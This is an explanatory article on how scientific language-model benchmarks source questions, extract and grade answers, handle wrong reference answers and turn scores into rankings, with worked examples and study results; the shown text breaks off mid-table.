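# Language-model benchmarks for scientific fields: question sources, answer extraction, sampling and model rankings

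## How a scientific benchmark turns responses into a ranking

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions, with answers and marking rules, that researchers use to compare several models. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text in response to text it receives (the prompt). Scientific benchmarks take their questions from a field such as chemistry, materials science, biology or physics. Developers use the scores to judge whether a change in training helped, and research groups use them to pick a model for their own work. Most readers see only the final table, which sorts the models by a single number.

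An *item* is a question together with its reference answer and marking rule. The reference answer is the one the benchmark treats as correct. It is occasionally wrong, in which case a model that answers correctly gets no credit.

### The steps in order

1. Define the field. "Chemistry" could mean a first-year exam or the questions a battery researcher asks in a week, and the two call for different items.
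2. Collect items from exams, papers, databases or experts. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, describe an astronomy benchmark for which a language model wrote five multiple-choice questions from each of 885 review articles, 4,425 in all.
3. Sample from the pool, since running every item on every model costs money. Items that share a topic, source, format or difficulty level form a *stratum*. Evaluators can draw from the whole pool at once or take a set number from each stratum.
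4. Prompt the model. Here the evaluators settle the wording, any worked examples, and how long the response may run.
5. Extract the final answer from the response, which may be one letter or several pages.
6. Mark the answer. The *grader* is whatever decides if it matches the reference answer: a rule, a program or another language model.
7. Average the marks for each model.
8. Order the models by their averages.

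Official guidance groups the steps into fewer stages. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has three: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), in which government evaluators from nine countries and the EU pool their advice, says that evaluators must settle the purpose first because every later decision depends on it. It also warns that once evaluators decide to mark by machine, they tend to favour abilities that a machine can mark easily. The marking method in step 6 can therefore change the purpose set in step 1, so that a benchmark meant to test chemistry ends up testing only chemistry questions with short answers.

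The usual average in step 7 is *accuracy*, the proportion of items a model answers correctly. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes two things this figure can be used to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly these items. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the items came, and it is more uncertain because a different draw of items would have given a different figure. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Across the 22 models NIST analysed, the chemistry questions were also harder than the biology or physics questions, so a larger share of chemistry would lower the typical score even if the models stayed the same.

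### One item, followed through

A standard exercise in general chemistry is to calculate the molar solubility of silver chloride in pure water at 25 °C from its solubility product, 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The salt dissolves into equal numbers of silver and chloride ions, so the solubility product is the square of the molar solubility. The reference answer is the square root, 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol/L. In the pool, the item might belong to a stratum labelled "solution equilibria, numerical, easy".

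Suppose a model solves this correctly and ends its response with "The solubility is therefore about 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ M at 25 °C." A chemist would mark it correct, but a program that takes the last number in the response would extract 25. A program that searches for "the answer is" would find nothing, and most benchmarks count such an extraction failure as a wrong answer. If the evaluators set a tight length limit and the model uses many words in its working, the response may be cut off before it reaches the final sentence.

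A grader can reject a correct answer even when it has been extracted properly. A character-by-character comparison treats "1.34 × 10⁻⁵ M" and "1.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol/L" as different because their digits and units don't match, though M is shorthand for moles per litre. A numerical comparison helps only if the tolerance suits the item. Since 1.34 is 3% above 1.3, a 1% tolerance rejects it and a 5% tolerance accepts it. If a model writes 13.4 µmol/L, the grader also has to convert units. Graders can also accept wrong answers. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 mol/L would accept 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, the result of omitting the square root.

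Chemistry benchmarks contain many items like this. *QCBench* (2025) has 350 quantitative problems across seven subfields, and *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) plots exact-match accuracy against tolerance-based accuracy for 40 open models. *QCBench* reports a gap between strict and tolerant marking and, for advanced models, interprets this as a sign of self-correction rather than formatting trouble. That may be true of some responses, but the silver chloride response involved no self-correction and would still add to the gap, because exact matching would reject it for having one more digit than the reference.

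### Why reading the answer became harder

Older multiple-choice tests mostly had no extraction step. The evaluator added "Answer:" after the question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option. The most probable option counted as the model's answer, so the evaluator always had a clear answer to score.

The method requires the model to answer at once, but models do better when they first write out their reasoning. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, ran five open models with and without reasoning on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Reasoning raised accuracy by 3.7 to 11.8 points. Evaluators who want to see what a model can do therefore have to let it reason, and then find the answer in a long text whose form they don't control. The same model sometimes put its answer in a box and sometimes wrote out the text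 of the option ("fornix") where the benchmark expected a letter. Between 3% and 7% of responses reached the limit of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before the reasoning was complete.

Models do not reliably give a bare answer when asked for one. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), models told to give only the final answer exceeded 16 tokens on an average of 43% of questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Individual models ranged from never doing this to always doing it. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 76% of the questions, and all 80 of its long answers in a checked sample contained a reasoning step. This variation matters for ranking because an extraction method designed for short answers will suit some models and not others. Evaluators now extract answers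 either with pattern-matching rules or with a further query to a model, and each method fails in its own ways.

### The formats in one programme

*SciEvalKit* (2025), an open toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and outside contributors, combines more than 15 existing benchmarks in six fields: life sciences, chemistry, earth sciences, materials science, physics and astronomy. Its material is fairly representative of what evaluators have to read and mark. Some items include images, such as medical scans and figures from papers.

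For multiple-choice items, the toolkit uses rules to map the response to an option letter. If the model wrote free text, a second step infers which option the text refers to. Fill-in items ask for a number, a chemical formula or a phrase. The silver chloride question would be a fill-in item, and the software would extract the number from the response, normalise the unit and compare the result with the correct answer, within some tolerance. Open-ended items, such as proposing a hypothesis, have no single right wording, so the toolkit measures overlap with a reference text or asks a language model to judge. For coding items, it runs the model's program against unit tests and counts how many pass.

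The benchmark marks responses with rules first and uses a judge model where the rules fail. The judge models come mainly from OpenAI's GPT series, which also has several models on the leaderboard.

Some scientific tasks don't produce right or wrong answers. In July, NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps its test data hidden from model developers. NIST's *AITE Test Results* describe a test on quantum dots, tiny devices that confine electrons. The model receives part of a measurement image and returns three probabilities, for no dot, one dot or two. The score is the mean squared difference between these probabilities and the experts' labels, so the best model has the lowest score. The programme opened with results from only one model, so there was no ranking.

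### Comparing two orders

To say how much a change in method alters a ranking, researchers need a measure of agreement between two orders of the same models. Suppose one version of a benchmark puts four models in the order A, B, C, D and another puts them in the order B, A, C, D. Four models make six pairs. The two versions agree on five pairs and disagree on one, A against B. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, which comes to the same as one minus twice the share in disagreement:

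tau = 1 − 2/6 = 0.67

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree.

Spearman's rho uses ranks instead of pairs. For each model, take the difference *d* between its two ranks, square it and add up the squares. With *n* models,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

In the example, A and B each move one place, so the sum of the squared rank differences is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Squaring gives large changes in rank more weight. If A drops from first to last and the others keep their order, three of the six pairs flip and tau is 0, while rho falls to −0.2.

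*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compares model rankings under four ways of asking the same questions, with and without worked examples or written reasoning. On GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA-Diamond comes, the average rho between the accuracy rankings was 0.24, and about 39% of pairs of models switched order. Random rankings would give values not far from these, averaging a rho of 0 with 50% of pairs switched.

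Both measures leave out some differences that users care about. They give a swap between first and second place the same weight as a swap between the bottom two, and a swap between models with nearly equal scores the same weight as one between models 30 points apart.

### Wrong scores, right order

A ranking can be correct even when the scores are badly off. Suppose model A truly answers 80% of items correctly and model B 70%, and the extraction rule misses one in ten of each model's correct answers. They then score 72% and 63%. Both scores understate the models' accuracy, but A still leads. The gap has shrunk from ten points to nine, which makes it a little harder to detect with a limited number of items. If the rule instead misses answers only from A, perhaps because A often puts its answers in a box, the ranking can change. Once the rule misses more than one in eight of A's correct answers,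 A scores below 70% and B takes first place.

A change in the scoring method can raise every model's score without changing the ranking. Cappello and colleagues scored four Llama models on 254 science questions using both plain and normalised accuracy. Normalising usually means adjusting each option's probability for the length of its text. The normalised scores were between 7 and 11 points higher, a large increase given that the plain scores ran from 20% to 26%. The order of the four models did not change, so tau between the two rankings is 1.

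Jo and colleagues found the harmful case on GSM8K. They extracted the answers once with a pattern-matching rule from a widely used evaluation toolkit, and once by showing each model its own reasoning and asking it to complete "Answer:".

| Model | Accuracy with pattern rule (%) | Accuracy with second query (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 91.1 |
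| R1-Qwen3-8B | 85.1 | 91.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 69.2 | 76.0 |

The pattern rule lowered R1-Qwen3-8B's score by six points and Qwen3-32B's by more than sixty. Of the ten pairs of models, six reverse order, three keep their order and one ends in a tie. The first column is hard to accept as a measure of arithmetic, because a model that could solve only a third of school problems would not reach 95% by restating its answers. A reader who saw only that column's five scores would have no sign of the fault and would conclude that the two R1 models were far better at mathematics.

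A ranking can also change without any mistake, because it depends on how step 7 combines the marks. *SciEvalKit* averages its text benchmarks within four abilities (knowledge, code, symbolic reasoning and hypothesis generation) and then averages the four results. Among the late-2025 models in its table, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 50.6, ahead of Qwen3-Max with 47.6 and GPT-5 with 47.2. But hypothesis generation has only one benchmark, so that benchmark determines a quarter of the total, while about half a dozen benchmarks share the quarter for knowledge. Without hypothesis generation, the averages are 49.4 for Qwen3-Max, 47.7 for GPT-5 and 46.9 for Gemini 3 Pro, which drops from first place to third with the same responses and marks.

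## Combining questions from exams, papers, databases and experts

Most scientific benchmarks mix several kinds of source. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) assembled 70,203 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science for *SciKnowEval*. A language model wrote some of them from papers and textbooks. The team reworded others from older benchmarks and made the rest by fitting database records into question templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84% on the biology questions written from papers and 34% on protein-property questions from a protein database. With gaps that wide, the mix of sources affects a model's overall score as much as the weights affected SciEvalKit's average.

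LlaSMol-Mistral-7B, a small model trained for chemistry, came last of 26 models overall, yet it was one of two that clearly beat the rest at generating molecules. It would have done better on a benchmark with more molecule generation. How much weight each source should get is a sampling decision, which comes after deciding which items are fit for the pool.

### What each source can test

Textbook exercises test whether a model can apply a standard method. Their answers usually come from a worked solution by someone who teaches the subject. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) took 1,340 questions from ten college textbooks on materials science and kept only those whose answer is a number or a formula. One asks for the minimum yield strength (the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently) of a spring steel, given a modulus of resilience of 2.07 MPa and a Young's modulus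 of 207 GPa. The answer is √(2 × 2.07 × 207,000) = 926 MPa. Solving it requires knowing one relation and keeping the units consistent, which is much less than choosing a steel for a real spring would require.

The typical errors come from copying. Zhang and colleagues scanned the books with character-recognition software, which can lose a minus sign or an exponent, and people then corrected each entry with a model's help. Exercises found online are less reliable. *SuperGPQA* (2025) is a set of 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate subjects from the M-A-P group and ByteDance Seed. Its annotators, including some of the experts, trusted exercise websites to confirm answers, and the team later spent a lot of time and money correcting the mistakes. Several leading models gave the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same wrong working. After that, the team let only experts choose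 sources, required them to supply a screenshot of each question, and gave first preference to textbook examples with solutions.

Experts can also write questions from scratch, which lets a benchmark reach topics that no textbook covers. The reference answer then depends on one person's judgement and on how carefully someone else checks it. Cappello and colleagues recruited 140 researchers to write and review questions for a benchmark spanning five sciences. Together with a language model, they produced 980 questions. Reviewers had assessed 317 of these and accepted 254, or about 80%. Cappello and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 25% because they divide by all 980 questions, including the 663 that nobody had assessed yet.

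Questions that a model writes from papers take little work to produce, and they mostly test recall. Feng and colleagues told their model to use only answers stated explicitly in the text, then had a model take the questions as an open-book exam to check that the answers were there. Two experts reviewed about 5% of the results. The team described the faults they found in a new prompt and had a model search the whole set for similar ones. These steps check that each question agrees with its passage, but they don't catch passages that are wrong or out of date. The review articles behind Cappello and colleagues' astronomy questions, for example, go back to 1963.

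Model-written options can also give the answer away. One sample from the astronomy set asks how a companion star affects the formation and detection of planets. Only the right option has two sentences and hedges with words like "can" and "potentially". A student who knew no astronomy but had taken a lot of tests might well pick it. The scores show no sign that a model does best on questions it wrote itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the set and got 77.6%, behind GPT-4o with 80.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 85.0%.

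Database records supply measured values, so questions based on them can test whether a model predicts properties correctly, such as whether a protein will dissolve or glow. Scores can also depend on whether its answers follow the database's conventions. GPT-4o answered 52% of SciKnowEval's fluorescence questions correctly without examples and 79% with three worked examples. Feng and colleagues take such gains as a sign of better reasoning, but the examples could equally have shown the model how bright a protein must be to be labelled bright.

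Unpublished results have a great advantage in that no model can have read the answers, though this lasts only until the answers are published. Questions based on them come closest to testing research ability, but the evidence for the answer is often a single laboratory's data that no outsider has reproduced. To test this ability, Cappello and colleagues use "lab-style" experiments, in which a researcher works with a model on a real problem, sometimes one with no known solution, for perhaps 4 to 12 hours while a second person guides the session. Each session produces a detailed account of where the model helped and failed, but ranking twenty models would take many sessions. NIST's hidden quantum-dot images are a compromise that takes less work.

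### Merging them into one pool

Combining questions from several sources requires a written definition of the field, because each source may define it differently. MatSciBench divides materials science into six fields and 31 subfields, including fatigue, creep and corrosion. *OmniMatBench* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 19 areas, including welding, powder materials and gemology. Both divisions are defensible, but a model's "materials science score" means something different under each. Pooling the two requires mapping both onto a single topic scheme, which is harder when a question has several labels. The spring-steel exercise, for example, has three (metals, mechanical properties, elastic failure). MatSciBench therefore also gives each question a primary category, so that the team can count it once.

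SuperGPQA's annotators translated questions into English and turned calculations into multiple-choice items with almost ten options on average. This makes marking easy but changes the task, because a model can now work backwards from the options or rule out the absurd ones. Student annotators were poor at judging whether the wrong options were actually wrong, so the conversion can also produce questions with two correct answers. MatSciBench keeps free-form answers and stores the unit in a separate field.

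Duplicate questions skew a benchmark, because a fact that appears five times has five times the weight. An exact text match finds only questions with identical wording. When Cappello and colleagues had GPT-4 write 752 climate questions from the reports of the UN's climate panel, some differed only slightly in wording and tested the same thing. Textbooks also overlap. Two of MatSciBench's ten books have the same lead author, William Callister, and cover much of the same material. The usual remedy is to turn each question into a vector that represents its meaning and have a person check the closest pairs.

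Checks for training-data overlap are the weakest part of most benchmarks that combine question sources. A model that saw a question and its answer in training may answer correctly from memory. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of memorised text in five small open models and found very little. But their method works only on models that researchers can run themselves, so it couldn't cover GPT-5 or the other commercial models near the top of their ranking. They had also chosen textbooks with solutions available online, where training data comes from. Feng and colleagues instead tried to prevent models from relying on memorised answers by having a model reword old questions and reorder their options. This works if a model has memorised only the letter of the correct option, but it does little if the model remembers the fact itself, and each rewrite can introduce a mistake.

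Expert review is slow, so teams use it sparingly. SuperGPQA first removed badly formatted questions by rule, then used seven models to find suspicious ones. Experts with full access to the web reviewed those, spending over 30 minutes on each. All seven models also appear in the benchmark's ranking. The team later dropped questions that models found easy, which may have lowered the scores of these seven by a few points relative to models that weren't used in the vetting.

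The last requirement is a record of where each item came from. Each of OmniMatBench's 3,171 questions has a file that gives the source, the reasons for any adaptation and the logic of the solution. A record should also include the benchmark's version, because the same name can refer to different sets of questions. Feng and colleagues list 7,059 questions for ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark that draws on exams, books and a knowledge base, while Cappello and colleagues, writing some months later, list just over 2,700.

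### Why database values need their conditions

Drug databases look like an ideal source of items, with a compound, a target protein and a number. The commonest number is the IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves a biological response such as the activity of an enzyme. It depends on how the laboratory ran the test. For a compound that competes with the enzyme's normal substrate, the standard relation is

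IC50 = Ki × (1 + [S]/Km)

Here Ki measures how tightly the compound binds (lower is tighter), [S] is the substrate concentration the laboratory chose, and Km is a constant for that enzyme and substrate. For a compound with a Ki of 10 nM, a laboratory that sets [S] equal to Km will measure an IC50 of 20 nM, and one that sets [S] to nine times Km will measure 100 nM. Both measurements are right, so an item that asks whether the IC50 is below 50 nM has two correct answers.

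Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, used ChEMBL, a large public database of published results, to compare values for compounds that two different assays (laboratory tests) had measured against the same target. With light filtering, 64% of the paired values differed by more than 0.3 log units (a factor of two), which is roughly the experimental error. More than a quarter differed by over a factor of ten. Kendall's tau between the paired values was 0.51, which means the two assays will put two compounds in opposite orders about a quarter of the time.

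Landrum and Riniker then kept only pairs whose recorded conditions matched, such as organism, tissue and cell type. This removed almost 99% of the data, but tau rose to 0.71 and the share of tenfold disagreements fell to 13%. Nearly half the remaining pairs still differed by more than a factor of two.

Ki values did no better, even though they should, since in principle they don't depend on the substrate. With light filtering, 30% of the Ki pairs differed more than tenfold, and strict filtering made the agreement worse. The cause was a cluster of 32 assays on one human enzyme, all from papers with the same corresponding author, whose results were sometimes inconsistent with one another. Tau rose from 0.27 to 0.67 once Landrum and Riniker removed 239 related assays. They could confirm the fault only by checking the original papers.

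They also removed pairs of identical values. Two separate experiments almost never give exactly the same number, so these were probably copies of an earlier result, and treating them as independent confirmation would count one measurement twice. They also removed pairs that differed by a factor of exactly 1,000, which were likely copies with a unit error.

People pool such data because a single assay rarely provides enough values to model a drug's side effects, according to *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data*. To remove the worst disagreements, *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* keeps a compound that has both kinds of value only if the two are within a factor of ten, which excluded 49 compounds. A statistical model can average over noise of that size, but a benchmark item has one reference answer, and any other answer counts as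 wrong. A safer item states the conditions, or asks which of two compounds was the stronger inhibitor in the same assay.

### What wrong reference answers do to scores and order

Suppose a share *w* of a benchmark's items have wrong reference answers. A model answers a proportion *p* of the sound items correctly, and on the faulty items it happens to give the same wrong answer as the reference a proportion *q* of the time. Its score is

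score = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *q*

If two models match the wrong references equally often (the same *q*), their order holds, as it did when an extraction rule missed equal shares of their correct answers. If *w* is 10% and model A is three points ahead on the sound items, model B overtakes it only if B's *q* is more than 27 points higher. Because that gap is large, moderate error rates should usually damage scores more than rankings.

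*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields. The exam's makers had screened submissions against leading models and kept those the models got wrong. This makes the exam harder, but it also favours questions whose reference answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* cites an audit that Andrew White of FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, published in July 2025. According to the audit's title, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

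In the first stage of the recheck, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models tried each question eight times. Internal reviewers then confirmed 668 items, accepting an item only if they had positive grounds to think both question and answer were sound. In the second stage, two expert teams independently repaired items that looked fixable, models proposed further repairs, and another set of experts chose or combined the results. This produced 1,143 revised items and left 689 as uncertain.

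Some faults were in the question. One chemistry item used wrong molecular masses, so no lipid could satisfy its conditions. Other faults were in the reference answer, such as a medical item that placed the damage causing an eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brain. Among the biology and medicine items that failed the first stage, 38% had a wrong answer. That figure excludes the items that passed, so the share among all biology and medicine items must be lower. This makes the result reasonably consistent with White's 30%.

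Zhai and colleagues report average gains of 7 to 10 points for eight models. Their results table has seven, with gains from 7.8 to 11.5:

| Model | Whole exam, original (%) | Whole exam, corrected (%) | Revised items, original (%) | Revised items, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
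| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The corrections did not change the models' order on the whole exam, except to break a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Some gaps narrowed a lot. For example, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 points to 1.8.

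The order did change when only the revised items were counted. GPT-5.2 went from third to first and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed Grok 4.1, so three of the 21 pairs reversed and tau was 0.67. GPT-5.2's new lead is only two to four points, so the change in order at the top is weaker evidence than the jump in scores.

The last two columns cover only items with a changed question or answer, because correcting a worked solution can't affect the marking. For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on these items. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the exam had faults that could lower a model's score, a much smaller share than the 1,143 revised items might suggest.

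The gains may be somewhat overstated. An item could go back to the experts if models strongly disagreed with its reference answer, but a wrong reference answer that the models also gave would have attracted less attention. Models also proposed some of the repairs, though experts made the final decisions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Most of the authors work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking had one of the smaller gains.

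### Errors that pass from one benchmark to the next

Benchmarks often reuse questions from other benchmarks. SciKnowEval took questions from MMLU, PubMedQA, SciEval and others, and SuperGPQA filled some gaps with open datasets. If the original question has a wrong reference answer, the copy will have it too, and a later correction to the original won't reach the copy unless someone recorded where the question came from. Rewording makes the source harder to trace, because a simple text search no longer matches the copy to the original.

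*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) identified errors in benchmark items from 114 models' answers to 20,986 items across seven benchmarks. Later benchmarks had inherited reasoning errors from GSM8K and faulty answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, sometimes in many generated variants of the same item.

Their method relies on the fact that stronger models should match a correct reference more often than weaker ones do. If the reference is wrong, the pattern tends to reverse. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, describes the chance that a model of ability θ matches the reference as

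P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, *c* is the floor set by guessing, and *d* is the ceiling that even the strongest model approaches. Land and Bikel fit each item once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. In the second case the curve falls as ability rises. The better this falling curve explains the responses, the more suspicious the item.

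GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled, but it did so by weighing the opinions of several strong models, so the detector and the judge may make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel treated every reference answer in GPQA Diamond, the hardest science set of the seven, as correct because checking the answers takes an expert. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about mislabelling in graduate-level science.

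SuperGPQA's experience with exercise websites is a reason for caution when all the best models choose the same option and the reference answer differs. The reference may be wrong, or the models may have memorised the same bad solution, and a table of responses looks the same in both cases. An expert can use statistics to decide which items to read first, but someone still has to solve the problem to find out which answer is correct.

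Land and Bikel also found a large difference in *q* between models. Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model (one trained to score other models' responses), agreed with wrong references 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have included the items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. In a benchmark with 10% wrong references, that difference would raise its score by four points relative to the others.

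### More items or better-chosen items

Builders of scientific benchmarks favor large question sets. Feng and colleagues argue that size makes an assessment more accurate and robust, and it does reduce the effect of chance in which questions are selected. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, object that a large set often has many questions on the same few topics. They propose a method, Comp-Comp, designed to cover a field fully with little repetition.

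It starts by turning source texts and questions into vectors, so that similar meanings lie close together. At each point it compares the density of source material, *f*(source), with the density of existing questions, *f*(questions):

gap = log(*f*(source) / *f*(questions))

A large positive gap means that a topic is common in the sources but rare in the questions, so a model writes new questions on it. A second rule limits repetition by admitting new source text only if its topic distribution has a low correlation with that of the existing collection.

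Chen and colleagues used this to build a benchmark about a university, with questions on its staff, courses and departments. They then tested five models on sets of open-ended questions of several sizes. The models ranked in the same order on 424 questions as on the full 24,591, of which 424 is 1.7%. On 1,189 questions the two weakest swapped places, but they were half a point apart. Scores were an average of 13.5% lower on the smallest set, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the full set having too many questions on topics the models know well. The two weakest models' scores, already very low, fell by about 30%, while none of the other three changed by more than 6%.

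This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that careful selection was responsible. Three of the models scored far above the other two, and many subsets would have preserved that gap. Testing the effect of selection would require a comparison with 424 questions drawn at random, which the results for the five models don't include. Preserving the ranking is also useful only if the ranking is sound, and this one was based on how far a response's wording overlapped with the reference. When five experts rated a sample of responses, they gave GPT-4 lower marks for correctness than Llama 3 8B, although GPT-4 had the higher overlap score.

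The evidence from medicine is weaker still. Chen and colleagues cut MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 1,273 items to 28, and the accuracy of the single model they tested rose from 68% to 79%. They count this as a success, but a higher score doesn't make a better test. The rise could also easily be chance, because the standard error with 28 items is about eight points. And since they tested only one model, we can't tell whether the 28 items would rank models in the same order as the full set.

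The two sides are partly concerned with different faults. Extra items reduce random error if they are sound and reasonably independent, but rewordings of one question are not independent. Better coverage corrects an unbalanced pool of questions, while more material from the same source does not. Neither fixes a wrong reference answer, which affects the score more in a small set. A single faulty item can move a score by 3.6 points out of 100 in the 28-item version of MedQA, and by less than 0.1 in the full version.

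## Finding the final answer in a model's response

A response to a science question usually contains working, a discarded guess or two and sometimes a check, along with the final answer. Answer extraction means finding that final answer, and grading then compares it with the reference answer. Someone who knows no chemistry can often extract the answer to a chemistry question, but would need some chemistry to decide whether 13.4 µmol/L agrees with 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol/L.

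The two steps are easy to confuse because a fault in either one appears in the score table as a wrong answer, even though the model had solved the problem.

### Six methods

The older method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options. It needs no extraction but gives the model no chance to reason, which may lower scores by more than the 4 to 12 points that Jo and colleagues found on MMLU. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models, which averaged 39.9% on MMLU by probabilities and 62.0% when they could reason before answering. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

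A strict pattern is a rule that searches the response for a fixed phrase, such as "The answer is", and extracts the text after it. Programmers write such rules as regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. A strict pattern rarely picks up irrelevant text, but it returns nothing if the model writes "so it must be C" instead.

Evaluators can chain several patterns so that each one runs only if the previous ones found nothing. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, built such a series for 15 benchmarks, including ChemBench. Their code looks for a phrase that signals a final answer, then removes any formatting commands around the answer. If it can't find an option letter in a multiple-choice response, it searches for the text of an option and returns the matching letter. They object that many science evaluations read only what the model puts in a box and count everything else as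 wrong. However, a bad match early in the series stops the search before a better pattern has run.

A prompt can also require an output format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to conclude with "Final answer: X", which let them reason first. When they told models to write only that line, the average score on GSM8K fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, probably because the models could not work through the steps first. On MMLU it fell by less than three points.

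The evaluator can also ask the model to restate its answer, as Jo and colleagues did with their second query on GSM8K. The model restates it with its reasoning mode off, and the evaluator then compares the probabilities of the answer options or reads a reply of a few words. The team admits that this requires an extra run for every item and that the restated answer sometimes differs from one given explicitly in the original response.

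The last method gives the response to a separate model. Jo and colleagues tried this by having eight models restate the answers. On Qwen3-32B's responses, three models with about a billion parameters or fewer produced scores of 86.3% to 86.9%, against 87.1% when Qwen3-32B restated its own answers. Models that small would score far lower on MMLU by themselves, so they must have been mostly reading Qwen3-32B's answers rather than working out their own. But R1-Llama-8B, the weakest of the five models under test, scored 68.8% with its own restatements and between 71% and 73% with those of the Qwen3 models from 8B up. Those models may have read its responses better, or they may have replaced some of its wrong answers with right ones. If they replaced answers, a strong extractor will inflate weak models' scores. The team recommends having the model under test restate its own answers.

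Some evaluators have a model extract the answer and mark it in a single step. This is convenient but makes errors hard to trace. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Jo and colleagues got scores from 3.1% to 93.9% for Qwen3-32B, depending on which of five models marked its answers.

### One response, several answers

Suppose an item asks which element has the highest first ionisation energy (the energy needed to remove one electron from an atom), with the options (A) boron, (B) carbon, (C) nitrogen and (D) oxygen. The correct answer is C. An invented response might run:

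> Ionisation energy rises from left to right across the period, so the answer is (D). But wait, oxygen has two electrons in one 2p orbital, and they repel each other, so one comes off more easily. That puts nitrogen above oxygen, and well above B and C. Final answer: `\boxed{\text{nitrogen}}`

The commands at the end come from LaTeX, a typesetting language, and would display the word "nitrogen" in a box. A person would have no trouble seeing that the model chose nitrogen. The methods give this:

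| Method | What it returns | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Whatever the model would say without reasoning | Unknown |
| A letter after "the answer is" | D | Wrong |
| Last option letter in brackets | D | Wrong |
| Last capital from A to D standing alone | C, the symbol for carbon | Right, by luck |
| Required form `"answer": "C"` | Nothing | Wrong |
| Everything after "Final answer:" | `\boxed{\text{nitrogen}}` | Wrong, if the grader expects exactly "C" |
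| Series starting from the last signal phrase and ending with option text | C | Right |
| Restatement, or a separate model | Probably C | Probably right |

Only the rule that requires a specific answer format produces an extraction failure. The other wrong marks come from rules that returned something, so counting extraction failures would miss them.

Extraction rules do sometimes mistake a stray capital, such as the symbol for carbon, for an answer, and science questions contain many of them. Jo and colleagues show a response in which Qwen3-32B boxed the text of an option. The strict pattern found nothing, a wider pattern found an answer in the reasoning before the final response, and the last-letter rule returned a C that was the unit in the option's text. Questions that ask for the *false* statement can also lead to errors. A model working through the options will write "A is correct"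 about a true statement, and a rule that searches for "is correct" may extract A.

### Five rules, five reasoning models

Jo and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters by running five open reasoning models on MMLU and extracting the answers with five rules. They adapted two rules from lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open toolkit. One matched an exact phrase, and the other matched an option letter in brackets near the end of the response. A third rule required the form `"answer": "C"`, following advice from the developers of Qwen3. The team also wrote two improved rules, one that accepted many more phrases, such as "the answer should be C", and one that took the last capital letter standing alone.

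Three of the models belong to one family, Qwen3, and differ in size (32B means 32 billion parameters). Their order kept changing:

| Method | Qwen3 models, best first |
|---|---|
| Strict phrase | 8B, 32B, 14B |
| Letter in brackets | 8B, 14B, 32B |
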